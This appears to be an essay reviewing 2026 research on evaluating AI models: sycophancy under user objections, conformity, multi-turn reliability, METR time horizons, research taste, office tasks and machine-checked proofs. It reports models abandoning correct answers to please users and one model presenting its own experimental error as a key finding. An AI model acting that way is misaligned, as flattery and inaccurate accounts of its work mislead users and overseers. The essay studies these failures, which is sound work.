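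An argument for a wrong answer can make models abandon correct answers more often than bare disagreement does. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered an MMLU question correctly. Seven models with reasoning off abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, although it had changed under 6% of its correct answers in all eight rounds of Li and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions and settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the arguments alone. Models abandoned correct answers 7 percentage points more often on average when told they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session.

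### Deference or a second look

Models also abandon answers they could have defended. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters favour agreeable answers over correct ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a good way to tell whether a model changes its answer out of deference or because it has reconsidered the problem. They asked models to follow two counters through many rounds of simple arithmetic and say whether one of them ended above a certain number. Then they asked for the answer again, either with an objection from the user or with the objection deleted. The comparison matters because some models change their answers even without an objection.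 On the longer problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for up to about a quarter of its answers, and anyone simply counting changed answers would have wrongly attributed those changes to the user's objection.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to objections by redoing the sum. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70% to 91% for most of the polite objections, and the great majority of replies with working ended on the right answer. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. When a user stated the contrary opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. When Haiku showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. Counting only changed answers would give both models a high sycophancy score, even though Sonnet was correcting its mistakes.

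Models also can't be put in a single ranking by how firmly they hold their answers. On short moral dilemmas, GPT-5-mini's answers moved by 38 points when a user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user questioned its answer. Claude Opus 5's answers hardly moved in either case. Across ten models, the two kinds of pressure produced almost unrelated rankings.

Changing an answer can also be reasonable without reworking the problem, because an objection is evidence. Suppose an adviser answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They would object to 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection is more likely wrong than right, and the adviser should switch.

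The objections in these experiments carried no such information, because the script objected either to right and wrong answers alike or only to right ones. The model had no information about the script, so some reconsidering seems fair. But that justifies only the first change of answer, because a user who has objected once will probably object again, and the ninth "You are wrong" therefore adds almost nothing to the first. It also doesn't justify calling Venus the Red Planet, since no poll of strangers should outweigh such a well-known fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which models moved further towards the user's view than the rules of probability support.

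### People under pressure

People also give way when others disagree with them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. Several other people, all working for Asch, answered first, and on most trials they gave the same wrong answer (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*). According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the real participants went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of these trials, even though the task was easy.

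That 32% and a model's rate of changed answers measure different things. Asch's participants heard the group's answers before giving their own, so they never had to take an answer back. To answer correctly, they also had to disagree aloud with a room full of people, a social risk that a model doesn't face.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adapted Asch's experiment for models by asking them to choose a word for a gap in a sentence. They asked six models from late 2026 each question a hundred times alone and a hundred times after a list of invented participants had all picked the same word. With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by 49 percentage points if the model often wrote the group's word on its own, but didn't rise at all if the word had a very different meaning. Asch's participants accepted answers they could see were wrong, and these models almost never did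 anything similar. However, no people did the word task. A sentence can also have several good endings, so a model that went along with a plausible word hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

Li and colleagues challenged only models, as did He and colleagues, so their results can't show whether models give up right answers more readily than people do. A student whose teacher said "You are wrong" nine times in a row might well start changing answers too, since teachers rarely say that about right answers.

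*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a shared protocol for people and models. Both chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one statement, and then chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. When people heard a single AI expert argue for one side, their accuracy didn't improve.

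Unlike a bare challenge, the debates contained new arguments. The starting scores were also far apart, which in the two-state model could by itself make one group's score rise and the other's fall. Suppose people and models alike had a 20% chance of dropping a right answer and a 42% chance of correcting a wrong one. A group that started at 41% would rise to 58%, and a group that started at 85% would fall to 74%. So the people's gain and Sonnet's loss don't by themselves show that people weigh arguments better. Carro and colleagues partly dealt with this by simulating mistaken beliefs in some of the models, and in most settings the models still gained less than the people had.

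Models may also find different arguments convincing than people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change their mind. Their judgements differed from human labels for the same cases 41% to 46% of the time, only a little better than chance, and the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. An examiner therefore can't assume that the objections that sway students will also sway a model.

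## Whether competence survives deeper questions and longer work

An examiner can object to an answer to test whether the candidate will stand by it. The examiner can also follow up with a harder question on the same subject, a question that builds on the last one, or a task that takes a day instead of a minute. These follow-ups can separate candidates who look the same on single questions.

Suppose Anna and Ben sit an exam on a hundred topics. Anna has mastered 90 of them and knows nothing about the other ten. Ben has a fair grasp of all hundred and a 90% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others. With one question per topic, both score about 90%. If the exam instead has ten linked questions per topic and gives credit only when all ten answers are right, Anna still passes 90 topics, but Ben passes only about 35 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

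| Questions per topic | Topics Anna passes | Topics Ben passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

The marking matters as much as the questions. With one point per right answer, both would score about 90% on the long exam too, and the examiner would learn nothing more from asking a thousand questions.

Most real candidates fall between Anna and Ben. Someone who has mastered half the topics and gets 80% of questions right on the rest would also score 90% on single questions, but would pass only about 55% of topics when each has ten questions. Ben would have to get about 99% of single questions right to match Anna at ten. A 10% error rate that is tolerable in a quiz would ruin a job with twenty steps, unless something catches the errors along the way.

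### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no interrogation is long enough to rule out a fraud completely. He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers just by searching a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies, not just on what they are.

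Block's argument shows that sensible replies over any fixed length of time don't logically guarantee intelligence. It doesn't show that anyone could build the machine he imagined, and Block didn't think anyone could. It also gives no reason to suspect that a real machine that talks well for an hour is searching a list.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that Block's machine would be too large to build. If the judge has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, the machine's list needs a thousand entries for one turn, a million for two, and 10⁸¹ for 27, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shieber's own estimate is more careful, but his argument depends only on this exponential growth.

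An interactive proof uses questions that a fraud couldn't predict to convince you of something you can't check directly. Say a friend claims he can tell two brands of cola apart. You can't taste what he tastes, but you can hand him unmarked cups in random order. A guesser has only about a one in a million chance of getting twenty in a row right. Shieber argues that the Turing test works the same way. A machine that has stored replies to only a tiny fraction of possible conversations will soon face one it hasn't stored.

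So a machine of any feasible size that keeps up a long, unpredictable conversation must be working out at least some of its replies. This doesn't establish that it works them out as a person would, or gets them right equally often on every subject. Calling this ability intelligence also requires a further premise, which someone who agrees with Block could reject.

Most benchmarks don't meet Shieber's conditions. Their questions are fixed, public and short, and any phone could store the answers to a few hundred of them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which recited nearly all of HumanEval with its solutions, was close to being Block's machine for that test.

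### Two questions at once

A simple way to lengthen a test is to ask two of its questions together. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) gave models pairs of multiple-choice questions and asked for both answers in one reply. The questions came from three sets, on biology and other academic subjects. Scores fell sharply, although Ivanov and Volkov had expected pairing to make no difference to what a model could recall. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of the usual four, GPT-4o mini got a third as many questions right as when they were asked singly.

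Some of this drop could come from the scoring method. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that gets half of single questions right could get only a quarter of the pairs. Its score would halve even though its accuracy on single questions hadn't changed. Ivanov and Volkov say they scored each question separately in one comparison, but they don't say so for the others.

Performance also dropped sharply when the pairs were laid out differently to test whether the format was confusing the models. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired chemistry questions helped, though both still did worse on pairs than on single questions. Showing models four solved examples made no clear difference.

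Another experiment used single questions but added city names as extra wrong answers. One question asked which body cavity contains the pituitary gland, and the options included Kyoto and Minsk, which anyone who knows any anatomy could rule out. Increasing the number of options from four to ten still cut scores by 9% to 13%.

The experiments therefore show that these models were easily distracted, which is a weakness, but they provide little evidence about depth of understanding because the two questions in each pair were unrelated. In the printed examples, one question is about drug resistance in influenza and the other is about bacteria in a laboratory dish. In a test of depth, only someone who understood the first question could answer the second. Ivanov and Volkov also left out models that reason before answering, which they expected to do better.

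An interviewer can find out more by choosing questions based on earlier answers. In *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one language model, GPT-4.1, interviews another. It starts with three questions from an existing benchmark and uses the results to set the difficulty of the next ones. A right answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. If the average is above 1, the next question is hard; if it's 0.5 or less, the next is easy. For example, a model that gets three medium questions right averages 1.5 and gets a hard question next, while a model that gets only one of the three right averages 0.5 and gets an easy one.

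The interviewer asks deeper questions by following links between texts that mention the same things. A question about a virus might lead to a passage about the disease it causes, then to one about treatment, and the new question draws on all of them. After up to three rounds, the interviewer writes advice on the model's weak points, without giving away answers, and the model tries the original questions again.

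That looks like the right design for finding the limits of a model's knowledge, but the main results measure the effect of the advice. After reading it, GPT-4.1 improved from 85.0% to 92.4% on questions from medical exams, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 91.0% to 94.6%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the interview had found the models' real gaps. It may have, but a good hint can help even if the interviewer hasn't found those gaps, and the accuracy figures don't show how many follow-up questions a model could answer before failing.

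Test scores may also understate what a model knows. GPT-4.1 fixed about half of its mistakes without being told the answers, so some of them may have been lapses on material it knew. A benchmark that scores only the first answer would count those lapses as gaps in knowledge.

### Instructions in instalments

In real conversations, people often ask for something before they have given all the relevant details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how language models handle this, using 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. One is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.

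Laban and Hayashi split each instruction into pieces and had a second model, acting as the user, reveal at most one piece per message. The user might first ask how long Jay needs, then give the rate of 20 an hour, then the target of 60, and only at the end mention the melting. A model that answers before that last detail will produce three hours, and then has to discard that answer.

The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores averaged 39% lower when the model got the instruction piece by piece than when it got the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 97% to 68% on code and from 90% to 64% on sums. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original scores, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.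 Scores fell even though the simulated user stopped as soon as the model gave a right answer, which in effect gave the model several tries at many tasks.

The models' own early answers seem to have been much of the problem. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution, and then patch it instead of starting again. In a further test, the user ended the conversation by repeating everything said so far. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 93% when it got the full instruction at the start. It had the same information both times, and the difference came from the answers it had already written.

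Laban and Hayashi say that the models mostly lost reliability, not ability. They ran each instruction ten times, and defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. But these measures make that conclusion hard to avoid. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in three, so a drop from eight to three would change neither measure.

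In the repeated runs, these models were more like Ben than Anna. The same model often solved a problem in one conversation and failed it in the next.

No people took part, so it's unclear how much of the 39% is specific to models. Human assistants would surely make some premature guesses too, though many would ask what else they should know. The models also weren't told that more information was coming.

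All 15 models are now out of date. Current models often work through long tasks that require them to read, run and correct their earlier work, which they could hardly do if they still got lost as easily. But these tasks usually come with full instructions at the start, so success at them doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

### From two hours to twenty-seven

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), from the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compared AI systems and human experts on the same seven problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster. With two hours each, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best system.

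The outcome therefore depended on the time limit. The models wrote and tested code within minutes, while the people probably spent much of the first two hours understanding the problem. After that, the people kept improving while the models mostly did not. A reader would have judged the models superhuman at AI research from the two-hour results alone, but half as good as an expert from the 32-hour results.

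Those models are long gone, and METR has since adopted a measure with the length of the task built into it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on each task, runs the model about eight times on each, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write such a curve as

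chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever k is.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. Experts have largely lost the lead they had on long tasks in 2024, at least on work of this kind.

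Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a complaint that people often misread METR's chart. The 27-hour figure is how long the tasks take a human, and the model may need far less time. The model also succeeds on only half the tasks of that length, a rate few employers would accept. If k is 1, meaning that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, 90% on three-hour tasks, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one for this sort of reason.

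Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model, since a task can take a person longer just because there's more to type. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and thirty minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

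The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and estimates the time for tasks where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method had underestimated the models in this respect.

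Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. As models improve, hardly anyone will be able to afford to give people the tests that could reveal the models' limits.

### Choosing the experiment and choosing the question

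A 27-hour programming task may still consist of many small steps in an obvious order. Research is harder to plan because each experiment should depend on the results of the last. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure how well models plan such research, using eight open-ended problems in AI. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding model carries out the experiments, and it is the same for every model tested so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research skill.

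Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline, which is a demanding standard because a typical expert would have done worse. A model that matches the baseline using half as much computing for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead of the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

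The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the sudden acceleration disappeared when Sherburn looked at the quality of the final results, where progress continued at a doubling every 14.6 months. Both can be true of the same experiments. If doubling the computing always adds one point to a result, a model that beats an expert by one point has a multiplier of 2, and a model that beats the expert by three points has a multiplier of 8. The multiplier matters to someone short of computing, but the final results are a better guide to how good the research is.

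TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one, which Sherburn also counts as part of research taste. Models seem weaker at choosing problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would match them on 50%, and another researcher would match them on an estimated 77%.

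METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This evidence warrants a little caution because, without an answer key, models are judged against the opinions of particular people. A model that disagrees with safety researchers about a proposal might be right. But if models were ahead of the researchers, there would probably be more signs of it elsewhere, such as a test design that METR's staff wanted to use.

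### Work that a manager would send back

Epoch AI tested six models on long, realistic tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of things they would require from an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the models met the full standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

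*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round with slightly older models, shows more clearly what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about those models' abilities. The later steps may have been competent, but the report was wrong because of an early mistake that the model did not go back and check. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given plenty of examples, put in so much information that the chart was hard to read.

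The standard is strict in the same way as the ten-question exam. If a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it will meet all of them in only 36% of its attempts. At 82% per requirement, that falls to about 2%. Work that fails the standard can be anything from useless to an hour away from acceptable, and an employee's first draft often needs corrections too.

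The zero is partly due to how Epoch AI picked the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making job because Fable 5.1 did it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, models will always look bad on the ones that remain. The failures also weren't uniform, since two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre in the November round.

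Even with those caveats, the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work looks real, and there's some evidence of it elsewhere. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks and standards of success presumably differed from METR's, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios, but differences in definition alone can't easily explain gaps this large.

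### Proofs that a computer accepts

In the same months, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

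Both proofs have versions that passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects any proof with a gap, however fluent the writing.

That is a severe test of depth. A prover that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step proof without error. The models also couldn't have reproduced a stored proof, because nobody had written one. Their training data did include earlier attempts, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which suggests that the models did more than rearrange those attempts.

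The proofs of 2026 rule out the general claim that AI can do only shallow mathematics, though very reliably. That suspicion was reasonable a year earlier. In the summer of 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that all five could be solved largely by doing the obvious thing. The sixth required abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps, and no language model even found the right answer.

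Systems that prove such theorems can still fail to plan a research project to Epoch AI's standard. Much of the reason is probably that a proof checker catches mistakes in proofs, while Epoch AI's experiment had no such check. If the prover that gets 99% of steps right learns immediately when a step is wrong and can try again, it needs only about 1,010 attempts to complete 1,000 steps. When GPT-6 Astra gave the other models too little room to write, no program rejected the step, and the error went into the report as a discovery.

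A system also needs to find a proof only once. If each attempt has a one in 200 chance of proving a theorem, a thousand attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one proof, and the checker will separate it from the failures. An employer can't use a thousand draft charts in the same way, because someone has to review them. The models can't be trusted to do the reviewing, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

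Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model inside a system built for research, while Epoch AI tested publicly available models. Some of the difference may be because the unreleased model is better.

The proof checker, Lean, does not by itself explain the depth of the system's work, because it only verifies that each step is valid. Any theorem has endless valid steps leading away from it, and a system that chose them at random would produce correct but pointless mathematics. The choice of direction therefore has to come from somewhere else. Mathematicians also rely on checks, from scrap paper to colleagues who find errors in their drafts, and people don't usually call their understanding shallow when they need a second attempt.

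So anyone who argues that models are shallow has to make a narrower claim, perhaps that their depth is unreliable when nothing outside the model corrects them. The evidence from conversations and office work fits that claim fairly well. The claim would also explain why it has been easier to hand models software work with thorough tests than decisions about what to research, where the first sign of a mistake may come a year later.

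## Breadth of knowledge and uneven ability

A company that hires a chemist for doing well in a two-hour exam also expects her to read a bus timetable, take a hint and notice a wrong address on a parcel. The exam tested none of this, but the company is rarely wrong. The same score from a model justifies far fewer of these expectations, because a model can be excellent at hard tasks and poor at ones that nearly everybody can do.

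### Why narrow tests work on people

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. Psychologists summarise this pattern with one number per person, called the general factor, or g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in intelligence-test scores.

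Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who beats 84% of people on the first test can expect to beat about 73% on the second. That advantage is modest, but it applies to almost any mental task. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* calls g, the general factor, one of the best predictors of performance at school and work. g also depends little on which tests people take. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that when a large group takes two different sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly.

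Nobody is sure why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. A single mental ability may be behind all the scores. Alternatively, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes, any two tests may share some basic mental processes, so their scores would correlate even without a single general ability. An examiner can ignore this dispute when all the candidates are people, but not when testing a model, because the model might lack whatever links the abilities in people.

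People who have a hard skill also usually have the easier ones. Children learn fractions before calculus, so a student who can do calculus can almost certainly add a half and a third. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives another example: if someone can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem, we can safely assume they can answer a common-sense question about time or space. Models routinely succeed at harder tasks while failing easier ones.

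Here are two invented bookkeepers, a human clerk and a computer program, with the percentage of each kind of task they get right:

| Task | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Copy an invoice total into the right column | 100% | 65% |
| Notice that the same invoice has arrived twice | 95% | 45% |
| Work out the tax on a sale abroad | 50% | 80% |
| Find a rule that few accountants know | 5% | 60% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

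A supervisor who sees the clerk get the foreign tax right can assume she also copies totals correctly. A supervisor who made the same assumption about the program would leave a third of the totals wrong. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the general point that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

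The tie also depends on giving each task equal weight. In an office where nine tasks in ten are copying totals and the rest are split evenly among the other three kinds, the clerk would get 95% right and the program about 65%.

### When a question measures something else

Psychologists have a way to check whether a test works the same for two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, start from a simple model of how a trait produces an answer:

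answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The trait is whatever the test is supposed to measure, such as open-mindedness. The intercept is the typical answer of someone with an average amount of it, and the loading is how much the answer changes as the trait increases. Noise is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question. Suppose a question on a five-point scale has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 per standard deviation. Someone two standard deviations more open-minded than average will answer 4, plus or minus noise. If the loading were zero, we could learn nothing about someone's open-mindedness from their answer.

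Test makers estimate the intercepts and loadings from a sample of the people they want to test. Measurement invariance means that the test also works the same way for another group. In symbols, with X for the answers, ξ for the trait and g now standing for the group,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of answers. Once you know how open-minded someone is, learning which group she belongs to doesn't improve your prediction of her answers.

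Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers infer it from how the answers to different questions vary together. They fit the equation to each group separately and check whether the intercepts, loadings and noise differ by more than chance would explain. If only the loadings match, the test has a weaker property called metric invariance. A given change in the trait then changes the expected answer to each question by the same amount in both groups, but the same answer can still reflect different levels of the trait.

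Sühr and colleagues' example is a statement from a personality test, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things." It is supposed to measure open-mindedness and nothing else. They compared published loadings from 470 people with loadings from 100 runs of GPT-4:

| Trait | Loading for people | Loading for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
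| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With standardised scores, squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation among people and about 6% among GPT-4's runs, where it explains no more than neuroticism does.

That comparison has a weakness, because it sets 470 different people against one model that answered 100 times. GPT-4's runs differed only because it picks words with some randomness. A person who filled in the form 100 times might also produce low loadings, since their open-mindedness would hardly change between attempts. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that other ways of creating variety, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, also failed to produce invariance.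 Testing hundreds of different models would be more convincing, though many public models are variants of the same few.

Unlike a personality test, a knowledge test has right answers. If a model correctly names the capital of Mongolia, its answer is right whatever the loadings are, and someone who needs a list of capitals can use it. Invariance matters only when someone draws a conclusion about ability from the score, such as that a model with 80% in geography knows the subject as well as a student with 80%. Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to school and professional exams, but their worked example doesn't include one. The invariance requirement therefore applies to knowledge tests too, but the numbers in the table can't be applied to them.

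On tests of knowledge, it should be easier to check whether people and models with the same total score get the same questions right. The early OSWorld results suggest that they often wouldn't, since the students did about equally well in every category while GPT-4o did far better at some than others. Even then, researchers could compare people and models topic by topic, so giving up human tests altogether, as the paper's title calls for, seems too drastic for tests of knowledge.

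### Putting people on the models' scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes the other way and reduces dozens of benchmark scores to one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the slope is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%, and a model one unit less capable 12%. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the fitted values let researchers compare two models that never took the same test.

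The capability numbers have no obvious meaning, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give them one by adding groups of people as if they were models. It took human scores from earlier studies and got a sensible order:

| Group | Capability | Benchmarks with a human score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
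| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench, MATH |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts, and GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The Lab concluded that the leading models had passed the average person in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025.

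The last column shows that these positions rest on little data. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer benchmark scores, a rule that only the skilled generalist would have met. Some of the scores are also doubtful. MMLU's creators partly guessed the expert score of 89.8%. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of eight teams solved. The two scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, come from one PhD student and one winner of three Olympiad gold medals. Both answered questions of every level, but the Lab treated their scores as results on the hardest level, which overstates their ability.

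Generalists who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. That is below the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark includes only questions that most such people got wrong, which partly explains the low score.

The sensible order also appears only after the Lab removes eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average person ranks above the domain expert.

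This happens because the scale bases a test's difficulty on how poorly models do on it. Suppose a set of picture puzzles has a difficulty of 3 and a science exam has a difficulty of 1.5, both with a slope of 1. An average person who gets 84% on the puzzles is rated about 4.7, while an expert who gets 81% on the exam is rated about 3.0. The expert would surely do well on the puzzles too, but each person took only one of the tests.

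The real data have the same gaps. Nine ordinary people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that were hard for models. Three volunteers each got a perfect score on VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball in a picture will roll. The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score raises the estimate as far as the method allows.

To test whether missing data caused the problem, the Lab filled some of the gaps with guesses. Wherever average people had scored above 90%, it gave the generalists and experts 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average person, but the average person still ranked too high. The Lab thinks this is because average people have no scores on the hard tests.

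More data would probably put the human groups in the right order, but it couldn't make a single scale fit both people and models. In the example, anyone who scores above 50% on the puzzles must have a capability C above 3, and should therefore score above 50% on the exam. But a real person might get 84% on the puzzles and 30% on the exam, and no value of C can produce both scores.

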